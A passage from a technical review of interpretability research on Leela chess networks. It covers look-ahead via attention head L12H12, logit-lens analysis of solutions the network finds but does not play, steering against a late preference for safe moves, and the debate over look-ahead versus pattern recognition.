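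An experimenter could test these explanations by weakening one of the lines, for example so that the move to c8 gives check but not mate. If the cross-link from c8 to f7 supports a comparison, cutting it should then change how strongly the network prefers the line that still gives mate. If the head instead fails to keep the lines separate, information about the harmless check on c8 might reach f7 and lower the score of a good move. The handmade positions can't settle this, because both lines end in mate and there are only a few examples. They are also unusual enough that the network doesn't always find the mate, so the head may not work there as it does in normal play.

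### Following the solution when another move leads

Cruz also noticed that in these puzzles, L12H12 strongly favours the link from the 3rd move to the 1st in the principal variation, even when the network ranks a different first move higher, as long as the principal variation has the AAC pattern. When the principal variation ended in mate but wasn't the network's top choice, the head still attended mainly to that variation's squares.

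So the head's role is not limited to the move the network finally plays. This is evidence against the simplest one-line account, in which the network chooses a move and then looks up its continuation.

Puzzle solutions often start with a sacrifice and end with a strong move on another square, and L12H12 responds to lines of this shape. The head may therefore follow the solution because of its shape, not because it is correct. Cruz's main set fits this reading, since L12H12 serves both lines when both have the AAC pattern, although at most one of them is the solution.

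L12H12 acts in layer 12, and the network's preference can still change in later layers. The network may favour the solution when the head is active but switch to the other move afterwards. In that case, it would have followed the line it favoured at the time, and we could call that line rejected only because of the later switch.

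## Solutions the network finds but does not play

In Cruz's puzzles with two good lines, the network gives each first move at least 30% of the probability, so his results apply only to moves that are close in probability. Sandmann and colleagues studied moves that often end up further behind the network's top choice. They found thousands of puzzles in which the correct first move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They then repeated the 2024 experiments on the line that begins with that move.

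### The logit lens

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a method from research on language models, to see which move has the highest probability at each layer. The method feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the policy head, skipping the remaining layers. The policy head then produces a full set of move probabilities for that layer.

Leela needs a modified version of the lens. In each layer, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each square on its own. Both steps turn a square's activations h into

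LayerNorm(α · h + update)

where α is about 2.34. LayerNorm brings the 768 numbers to a standard average and spread, and then multiplies them by learned factors. Anyone who simply skips the later layers also skips this rescaling, which the policy head relies on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set all later updates to zero but keep the rescaling. They also remove the constants that the later layers would add. This last choice matters little, since keeping the constants in LayerNorm changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

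The lens Sandmann and colleagues used has no trained parts. Some other versions add a small converter to each layer, trained to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between middle layers and output that the researchers were looking for. But an untrained lens may miss information that a middle layer stores in a form the policy head can't yet use, so a low probability in the lens is weak evidence that the network has ignored a move.

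The lens seems to recover real preferences, because the moves read from later layers are stronger. In a tournament between the layers, which are numbered 0 to 14, the moves read before the first layer earned an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, had already reported strong upward trends in playing strength and puzzle solving.

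Sandmann and colleagues also followed the ranking of moves through the layers in 10,000 positions from games between computers. They measured entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is high when a layer spreads its probability over many moves and low when it concentrates on one. The median entropy stays roughly constant across the layers. They also used Kendall's τ to compare each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Kendall's τ is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12, and then rises sharply.

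The network's policy is about equally concentrated at every layer, but the moves it favors change, so it doesn't usually favor one move early and then keep raising its probability. In the running example, a rook move to c4 that attacks Black's queen has a probability of 69% after layer 4, while the knight sacrifice has only 0.1%. The rook move leads until layer 8. The knight sacrifice takes the lead at layer 9 with 15%, reaches 53% at layer 12, drops to 33% at layer 13 and finishes at 71%.

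These changes in the leading move don't show that the network looks ahead along several lines. A layer can favour the rook move because the move attacks a queen, without representing anything that happens afterwards. To learn whether the network represents a continuation for a move that once led, experimenters have to patch squares, cut links or train probes, as they did for solved puzzles.

### A mate that loses its lead

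In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined in detail, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next turn. Every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind, according to Stockfish. The table gives the probabilities of six moves at selected layers.

| Move | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
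| Queen takes f1 (solution) | 0.5% | 45.7% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 0.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3 | 1.1% | 15.0% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

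The solution becomes the most probable move at layer 0, but probably not because the network has found the mate. Four queen captures, including the solution, have 98% of the probability at that layer. A simple preference for captures would explain this.

At layer 12, the solution's probability rises from 60% to 88%, while that of the other capture, on h2, falls from 23% to 3%. Look-ahead may cause this change, since L12H12 acts in this layer. Two layers later, the solution has dropped to 5.8% and the most probable move is the queen's retreat to c8, which never had more than 0.13% up to layer 12.

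Sandmann and colleagues call a position like this a forgotten puzzle. To collect more of them, they went back to the 900,000 Lichess puzzles, applied the usual limits on the weak network, Little Demon 2, and left out mates in one. The correct first move had to rank first at some middle layer but not in the output. The full network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. 8,648 puzzles passed, about one for every 2.7 of the 23,601 in their solved set. They also ran the lens on four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations, and found forgotten puzzles in all four.

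The definition of a forgotten move is lenient. It includes moves that ranked first at only one early layer, where the network often favours obvious captures, and moves that narrowly miss first place at the end. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate ends with a probability of 35.99%, just behind a quiet pawn move at 36.12%.

Still, the forgotten solutions have a lot in common. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The correct first move gives check in 76.9% of them and captures something in 77.9%, but the network replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two.

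### Look-ahead from the move the network drops

The network may drop these solutions because it fails to look ahead to the moves that follow them. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the same patching, ablation and probing experiments on puzzles with dropped solutions as on solved puzzles, always following the correct line rather than the one the network plays.

The researchers first needed corrupted boards. For solved puzzles, a corrupted board must lower the correct move's probability below 10%. Many forgotten moves are already below 10%, so the researchers instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0. Of the 8,648 puzzles, 7,460 had a suitable board, and 5,597 remained after they removed puzzles in which the relevant squares overlap.

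Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles. In the middle and late layers, the 3rd move's target square (grouped with those of any later moves) mattered far more than other squares. After layer 11 its effect declined, and the 1st move's target square became the most important. As an estimate of how often look-ahead is present, patching the 3rd move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of random-square patches in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles.

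The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves its log odds less room to fall. That explanation is doubtful, because log odds have no lower limit. For patching, a more likely reason is that the corrupted boards are milder. They have to lower the correct move's log odds by only 1.0, compared with at least 2.2 in solved puzzles.

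In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, cutting head L12H12's link from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square lowers the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. In 61.6% of them, this one link has a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 links combined. In the example with the queen capture on f1, cutting the link lowers the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log odds.

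This last figure is easier to interpret than the results for puzzles with two good lines, where one move's gain could reflect the other's loss. Here the measured move is the one the network rejects. The link writes only to f1, which the policy head uses to score moves that start or end there. Any effect on moves elsewhere has to pass through the last two layers. For the capture's probability to fall this far without a change in its own score, all the other moves together would need about six times their original weight in the softmax. It is far more likely that the capture's own score fell.

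Cruz linked four other heads to look-ahead. Two of them, L12H17 and L13H3, behave much like L12H12 on forgotten puzzles. The other two, L11H10 and L11H13, which matter mainly in puzzles where all three moves land on the same square, show no visible effect.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead helps rank the solution first at layer 13. They cut links in the 2,068 puzzles where the solution ranks first at that layer and patching indicates look-ahead, then read the result with the lens.

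| Links cut | Solution loses first place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd to 1st move in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 3rd to 1st move in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The solution often leads only narrowly at layer 13, with a median probability of 39%, so even largely unrelated cuts sometimes move it out of first place. The log odds column is therefore the better guide, and it shows a much clearer difference. The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds, because information about the 3rd move can reach the 1st move's square by other routes. Even so, the solution stays in first place in more than half of the puzzles when they cut both links. Some of those solutions may rank first because the network tends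 to give checks and captures high probability.

The result holds without selecting puzzles in which patching had already found look-ahead. Among all 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the solution ranks first at layer 13, cutting both links removes it from first place in 32.2%, compared with 8.4% for the control.

Probes can also predict the unplayed continuation. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the probe the target square of the correct first move instead of the network's move, it predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random weights also do worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones.

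The probe might make little use of the first move, as with solved puzzles. That matters less here, because the square it finds belongs to the continuation of a move the network doesn't play.

### A late preference for safe moves

If the network represents the mate but plays something else, another influence must outweigh it. Much of the change happens at the end of the network. The solution ranks first in about 44% of forgotten puzzles at layer 13 and in 63.4% after the last attention step. That step must therefore move many solutions back into first place, and the feed-forward step after it displaces them again.

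Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favour safe moves. To test this, they measured how much each layer's preferred moves change certain features of the position, using scoring terms that programmers wrote by hand for Stockfish 8. For a feature c, such as the safety of the player's king, a layer's preference is

Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

summed over all legal moves m. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move raises it by 30. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80% and the quiet move 20% has a preference of −10. If the probabilities are reversed, the preference is +20.

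The analysis covers four features: the safety of the player's own king, the weakness of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers lean towards attack. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats, and by the end of the network the preferences for all four features are similar.

A shift that coincides with the loss of the solution need not cause it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network by changing its activations in a chosen direction:

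h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · g / |g|

Here g is the gradient of the full network's preference for a feature, averaged over ordinary positions. It gives the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the preference. The strength α ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, and negative values weaken the preference. For each layer, the researchers chose the best α on half of a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. They also tried 50 random directions as a control.

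Steering worked best at layer 13, when it reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. The network then solved 92.4% of the puzzles, up from 88.6%. Steering in random directions was much less effective. With the best setting (α = −0.5), the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

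These results show that making the network less cautious is often enough to bring the solution back, but they don't fully establish that caution is what normally removes it. Sacrifices and other forcing moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a general push towards aggression would raise the score even if the network had found nothing beforehand. In the collection of 10,000, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those whose solution had never ranked first at any layer. Together with the 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 280 gains were forgotten solutions and about 240 were solutions that had never ranked first under the lens.

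The lens may have missed some of those 240, and forgotten puzzles did respond more strongly. Caution is a plausible main cause, though Sandmann and colleagues say they don't yet know how the network implements it.

The search that the network learns to imitate favours the solution in almost all of the forgotten puzzles, so the training target does not appear to explain why the network prefers the quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search with its original training settings, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. By the network's own training loss, layer 13 is closer to this target than the final output is in 77.5% of the puzzles.

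In the example with the queen capture on f1, if the search gave the capture the average share of 93.1%, that move's part of the loss would be −0.931 · ln(0.306), or about 1.10, at layer 13 and −0.931 · ln(0.058), or about 2.65, in the final output. Training would therefore have strongly favored keeping the solution if such positions had been common. Sandmann and colleagues think that these positions most likely never came up, and that the network applies a preference that works well in other positions. Overall, the last layer raises the playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268.

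### Future moves of a rejected line

The forgotten puzzles provide the best evidence so far about lines that the network rejects. In these puzzles, the network encodes the 3rd move of a line even when it doesn't play that line, and this information affects the probability of the line's first move.

However, every forgotten solution was the top-ranked move at some earlier layer. A network that follows one line at a time, starting from the top-ranked move, would produce the same results if that move changed near the end. The queen capture on f1 had a probability of 60% after layer 11 and 88% after layer 12, so it was clearly ranked first when L12H12 acted. The link may have been part of following that line, and the information could have stayed on f1 after another move became top-ranked.

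In some puzzles the solution isn't the top move at that point. In one, a pawn sacrifice on g5 wins the queen, but at layer 12 the lens gives the sacrifice a probability of only 0.8%, while a quiet queen move to d3 leads with 29%. The sacrifice jumps to 42% at layer 13, then falls to 11% in the final output, behind the queen move. In a puzzle the network solves, a knight check on d6 makes a similar late jump, from 1.7% at layer 12 to 24% at layer 13 and 65% in the output.

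If the lens is accurate at these layers, the network may have been working on both solutions while other moves ranked higher. But the lens can miss information in the middle layers, and the published analysis doesn't give the effects of cutting links in these two puzzles. It would help to sort the forgotten puzzles by the move that ranks highest just before layer 12, then cut the solution's link only in puzzles where that is another move. A clear drop in the solution's log odds would be much harder to explain if the network followed one line at a time.

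### The move the network plays instead

Sandmann and colleagues tested what follows the solution, but not what follows the move the network plays instead. In the example, they showed that the choice depends on what follows the queen capture on f1. We don't know whether the network also represents what would follow the queen's retreat to c8.

Two explanations therefore remain. The network may look ahead from both moves and choose the wrong one, or it may look ahead only from the capture and pick the retreat because such moves are usually safe. The preference for safe moves fits the second explanation somewhat better, since that preference requires no information about later moves. The second explanation resembles Jenner's suggestion that the network falls back on a safe move, except that here the line it drops is winning.

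The continuation of a quiet move is hard to test, because there is usually no single 3rd move to look for. But in 31.7% of forgotten puzzles, or about 2,700, the network chooses a check or a capture, which often leaves the opponent with few sensible replies. Some of these puzzles should have one clear continuation after the solution and another after the move played, so an experimenter could look for both in the same pass.

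### Value estimates from separate passes

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the move the network chose, which looks like a comparison between the two moves. In the example, the output gives Black a 99.8% chance after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

To get these numbers, Sandmann and colleagues played each move on the board and ran the network again on the new position. This gave the network two extra passes, each with one move fewer to look ahead. From the original position alone, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 1.4%. Over all forgotten puzzles, the average estimated chance of winning rises from 21.6% in the original position to 75.6% after the solution.

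The low estimate for the original position also bears on Jenner's suggestion that the evaluation works like a maximum over the available lines. If it did, one line that the network recognised as winning would be enough to raise it. In forgotten puzzles it is closer to an average over the moves the policy might play:

V(position) ≈ Σ p(m) · V(position after m)

The right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the network outputs. So although the network encodes the next moves of the winning line, its evaluation mostly reflects how likely the network is to enter that line.

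The same calculation gives a minimum for the average probability that the network assigns to these solutions. The solution accounts for 56% of the 23.0%, or about 13 percentage points. A chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so the solution's average probability must be at least 13%. Many forgotten solutions are therefore not as far behind as the capture on f1, and the results are weaker evidence about moves that the network gives 1% or 2%.

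When Leela uses search, it recovers forgotten solutions after enough visits, because the network evaluates the position after the solution well. The search would need fewer visits if it used the probabilities from layer 13, which gives the solution a higher prior than the final layer does.

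## Comparing lines or recognising patterns

The 3rd move of a line can affect the score of its 1st move, both in puzzles with two good lines and in puzzles whose solution the network finds but does not play. Several computations could produce this effect, and not all of them require the network to follow more than one line.

### Starting from the first move or from the mate

Jenner described to Filan two ways the network might look ahead. It might consider several first moves, work out a good follow-up for each, and score each first move by what it leads to. Or it might notice a move it would like to play later, such as a mate, and look for a current move that prepares it. Jenner said his group's experiments don't distinguish between the two.

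In the running example, a network that works forward starts with candidate moves such as knight to g6, then computes that the pawn capture and the rook mate follow. A network that works backward first detects that a rook on h4 would give mate if the h-file were open, then detects that the knight sacrifice makes Black open it.

Working forward requires several lines, because follow-ups can guide the choice of first move only if the network computes them for more than one candidate. A network that works backward from a strong future move needs only one line. It could also detect two strong future moves and prepare both without comparing their outcomes, which would explain the results for puzzles with two good lines.

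The attention head L12H12 carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, but this doesn't show that the network works backward. The policy head scores the knight move from that move's start and target squares, so a network that works forward would also have to bring its result back to one of them.

The order of events would be more informative. If the network works forward, a move should be a candidate before the network evaluates its follow-up, but if it works backward, the move may become a candidate only after information about the mate arrives. The logit lens gives examples of both. The queen capture on f1 had the highest probability from layer 0, long before L12H12 acts, while the pawn sacrifice on g5 rose from 0.8% at layer 12 to 42% at layer 13. This is weak evidence, because a network could process a candidate without giving it a probability the lens can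 detect.

Missed mates in one are hard to reconcile with working forward, because a network that evaluated the position after each first move would find them without looking further. Sandmann and colleagues found immediate checkmates among the solutions that the network drops, and BT4, the Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied, assigned an immediate mate a probability of only 28.8%. If these networks work forward, either they skip some candidate moves or something else overrides the result.

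Working backward fits less well when there is no obvious goal to start from. Cruz's puzzles with two good lines contain no mates, and the head L12H17 is more active in lines that don't end in mate. If winning a piece also counts as a goal, the network would need a way to choose among many goals, because nearly every position offers some future move that would win something if the opponent allowed it.

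### Patterns that span several moves

A critic who debated the 2024 paper with Jenner online proposed a third explanation: the network has learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would suggest the move too often. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

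This network would also need information about h4, because the pattern holds only if the rook can safely land there. Patching h4 would therefore make the knight move less likely, as Jenner and colleagues found, even without the network looking ahead to the position after the rook move. The critic argued that such experiments cannot, even in principle, distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead. Cruz also acknowledges that his results don't settle whether the network plans or does "sophisticated pattern matching".

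The pattern explanation doesn't require the network to look ahead along any line. It also easily accounts for puzzles with two good lines, since two patterns can match the same position, and each would depend on its own squares.

Pattern recognition is a weaker explanation for how widely the network reuses the same parts. If the network had stored each tactic separately, we would not expect one attention head to serve so many of them. L12H12 responds when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere, and Cruz found that this can happen at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. In some five-move puzzles (11223 and 12223), the head also carries information from the 5th move's target square to the 3rd's. That link would add little if the network were only matching a pattern to recommend the 1st move, but it could help the network work out the line step by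 step, because the 5th move makes the 3rd worth playing.

Jenner replied to the critic that patterns and look-ahead lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for only these exact squares, or a version that also works on the other side of the board. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6, because capturing there would expose the king. With enough generalisation of this kind, the pattern becomes a general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same machinery across many kinds of position.

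Lin and colleagues found a feature in layer 8 of BT4 that seems to belong in this middle ground. It is active on squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. This description is correct for 98.3% of the feature's activations, but the feature is active in only 39.5% of the cases that fit the description. It registers a possible check up to two moves away, but that check needn't be part of any particular line.

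According to the critic, look-ahead differs from pattern recognition mainly in how a network handles combinations it has never seen. Suppose no training game contained a piece that blocks the rook's check on h4. A network that looks ahead could still reject the sacrifice by combining what it has learned about bishop moves and about blocking checks, while one that only recognises patterns would play it.

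To test this, the critic proposed a thought experiment in which a network is trained both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but one tactic is left out of the examples for mate prediction. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict mates that use that tactic, because it can follow its own moves to the end. Jenner expected the network to succeed with a narrow tactic in any case, since both outputs share most of their computation. He was less sure about a broad category such as all back-rank mates. He and the critic therefore disagreed about what a positive result would mean.

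Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces, offers a rougher test of unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a 270-million-parameter transformer by Ruoss and colleagues that plays without search. It reports a rating of 2750 in standard chess and play closer to amateur level in Chess960. Apart from castling, the pieces move as usual, so a general look-ahead procedure should still work. The drop therefore suggests that much of the model's strength depends on familiar positions. But look-ahead also depends on judging the positions it reaches, and the model may fail at that instead. The model also isn't a Leela network, and it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

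### Leela on composed chess problems

The critic also ran tests on Leela itself. They used "calculation" in the chess player's sense of making moves in one's head to see and evaluate the resulting position. The critic reasoned that if Leela chooses the first move of a combination because it has calculated the mate, its value output should also show that it is winning, but that the value output might stay moderate or low if Leela recognises the move from a pattern.

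The test positions were chess compositions, which are puzzles people invent, usually with solutions that are hard to guess. They look unlike positions from ordinary games, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle. The critic collected 193,704 of them from the website of a German association for chess composition. Removing problems with invented rules and checking solutions with Stockfish left 54,424 in which White moves first and wins. Many of these have several winning moves, and the challenge is to find the fastest, which Leela isn't trained to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

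Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. The critic then looked for signs of calculation in four ways:

| Comparison | Expected with calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved, by length of mate | Longer mates harder | Longer mates solved more often |
| Chance of winning, by length of mate | Less confidence in longer mates | About 40% in solved mates of any length |
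| Chance of winning, solved and unsolved | Much higher when solved | About 40% against 30% for mates |
| Chance of winning in solved problems, by material | High even when White has less material | Falls to zero when White is far behind |

The critic granted that these results don't rule out look-ahead altogether. Leela might rely mostly on patterns, with look-ahead occasionally helping. But the critic concluded that look-ahead can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles or at predicting results.

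The first comparison is hard to interpret. As the critic noted, the composer of a short mate has fewer later moves to make interesting, so the first move may have to be more surprising. The longest mates also go well beyond the look-ahead that Cruz found. The effects he found are already small at the 7th move (the player's fourth), so Leela probably solves a mate in eight without following the line to the end. That supports the critic's view of those problems, but it doesn't show how Leela solves mates in two or three.

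The other three comparisons assume that look-ahead in the choice of move must also appear in the value output. Sandmann and colleagues' later results make this doubtful. In forgotten puzzles, the network looks ahead along a winning line, yet its value output stays low, close to an average over the moves the policy might play. Suppose the same holds for compositions, and the network gives the correct move 50%, rates the position after it at 75%, and rates the positions after all other moves at 5%. Its estimate would then be

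0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 5% = 40%

which happens to match the critic's figure for solved mates. So a moderate value is compatible with look-ahead. It is harder to reconcile with the informal test that Jenner described to Filan, in which the evaluation stayed high as long as one of two mating moves was left untouched.

### Jenner's reply to the critic

Jenner's own explanation was that many of the compositions are too hard for Leela. It may get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural, without identifying why it works. He pointed out that his group had tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle that a much weaker network could also solve. He offered to test some predictions of his own if the critic shared the compositions.

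The critic had considered using a weaker network to filter the puzzles, but expected someone to object that this would select puzzles poorly suited to transformers, so a larger transformer's difficulties with them would prove little.

By the end, their positions were fairly close. Jenner found it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, since his group had tested a narrow set of puzzles, but he didn't think the critic's results ruled out a larger part. The critic argued that a network that develops a real search algorithm should reach a turning point, after which it needs less stored knowledge and discards some of it, and didn't believe Leela had reached that point. Jenner was unsure there is a clear turning point, but he too expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

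The critic also suggested training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt to these quickly, but ordinary tactical patterns would help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly through something closer to pattern recognition, so he wouldn't have taken fast learning as proof of general look-ahead.

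In his interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead takes place in every position, because it is probably hard for a network to switch off a mechanism completely. In many positions the look-ahead would make no difference, since simpler rules already settle the move. If so, the same network could produce both the weak effects in some puzzles and the critic's results.

### Attempts to redirect the network

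Jenner says his group never made the network switch to another chosen move by adding a direction from a probe. Subtracting such a direction harmed play, but no more specifically than other changes of similar size, so the damage may have been unrelated to the future move.

The bilinear probe at least gives a direction to try. In the made-up position, its score for a rook move to c8 after the queen move to d7 is (U h_c8) · (V h_d7), plus a constant. The change to c8's activations that raises this score fastest is in the direction

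g = Uᵀ V h_d7

An experimenter could add a multiple of g to c8's activations before layer 12 and measure the queen move's probability. Adding g must raise the probe's score, but the network may use c8's activations in some other way. A control would add an equally large vector that leaves the probe's score unchanged. If only g made the network play the queen move, we could say that the network had chosen the move because of its follow-up. Making the same change in a position where the rook can't reach c8 would help test the pattern explanation, because changing one square should not trigger a pattern with many conditions when the other conditions aren't met.

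No later study of Leela appears to have done this, though several have changed its choice of move by other means. The steering by Sandmann and colleagues recovers most forgotten solutions, but it makes the network's play less cautious in general and doesn't specify a future move. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) fits interventions on a Leela network with six residual blocks, using puzzles that feature forks, pins and skewers. Its method directly rewards the correct present move, so even complete success wouldn't show that the network's choice depended on a later move.

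Lin and colleagues come somewhat closer, in the position where BT4 underrates a queen mate on h7. They took a feature that marks squares defended by an opposing rook and copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended h7. The probability of the mate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, or by 1.37 in log odds. This edit inserts a false fact about the current board. They also edited a feature that concerns the future, the one for checks within two moves. Copying its activation from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of White's pawn capture on g7 from 35.78% to 32.58%, or by 0.14 in log odds. Both edits made a move less likely by adding a danger, but neither made the network play a move it had rejected by giving that move a good continuation.

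### Evidence from other networks

Nearly all of the causal evidence about future moves comes from T82, either the original network or the copy that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned. Researchers have tested other chess networks more narrowly.

| Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T82 and its fine-tuned copy | Patching, cut links and probes on thousands of puzzles | Future moves readable, and often important for the choice |
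| Four other Leela transformers | Logit lens on 10,000 puzzles | Forgotten puzzles in all four |
| BT4 | Features for selected positions | One worked example of look-ahead |
| Image model that draws its move | Probes on a million puzzles | Reply and follow-up readable |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Play in Chess960 | Large drop in strength |

The four other Leela transformers have 10 or 15 layers, use 256, 512 or 768 numbers per square, and come from several generations of training, so forgotten puzzles are not specific to T82. But Sandmann and colleagues did their patching, cutting and steering only on T82, and the logit lens by itself is not evidence of look-ahead.

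Lin and colleagues report that one of their BT4 examples reproduces the look-ahead found in 2024 and reveals a more complete chain of computation behind it. This makes it less likely that look-ahead is peculiar to T82, though a single position can't show how common it is. The head L12H12 is specific to T82. Another network could do the same job with a different head or with several, so researchers would have to search for the mechanism again.

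All these Leela transformers also normalise a square's activations after adding each update, while many language models normalise them beforehand. Sandmann and colleagues point out that no Leela transformer normalises them beforehand, so they can't tell whether the late loss of solutions comes from this design, from chess, or from something more general.

Jenner suggested to Filan that researchers could also study networks that learn chess from lists of moves and never receive the board as input. Such a network has to compute where the pieces are before it can look ahead, so an experimenter would need probes even to find the current position. Jenner was less confident that these networks look ahead at all, because they play much worse than Leela.
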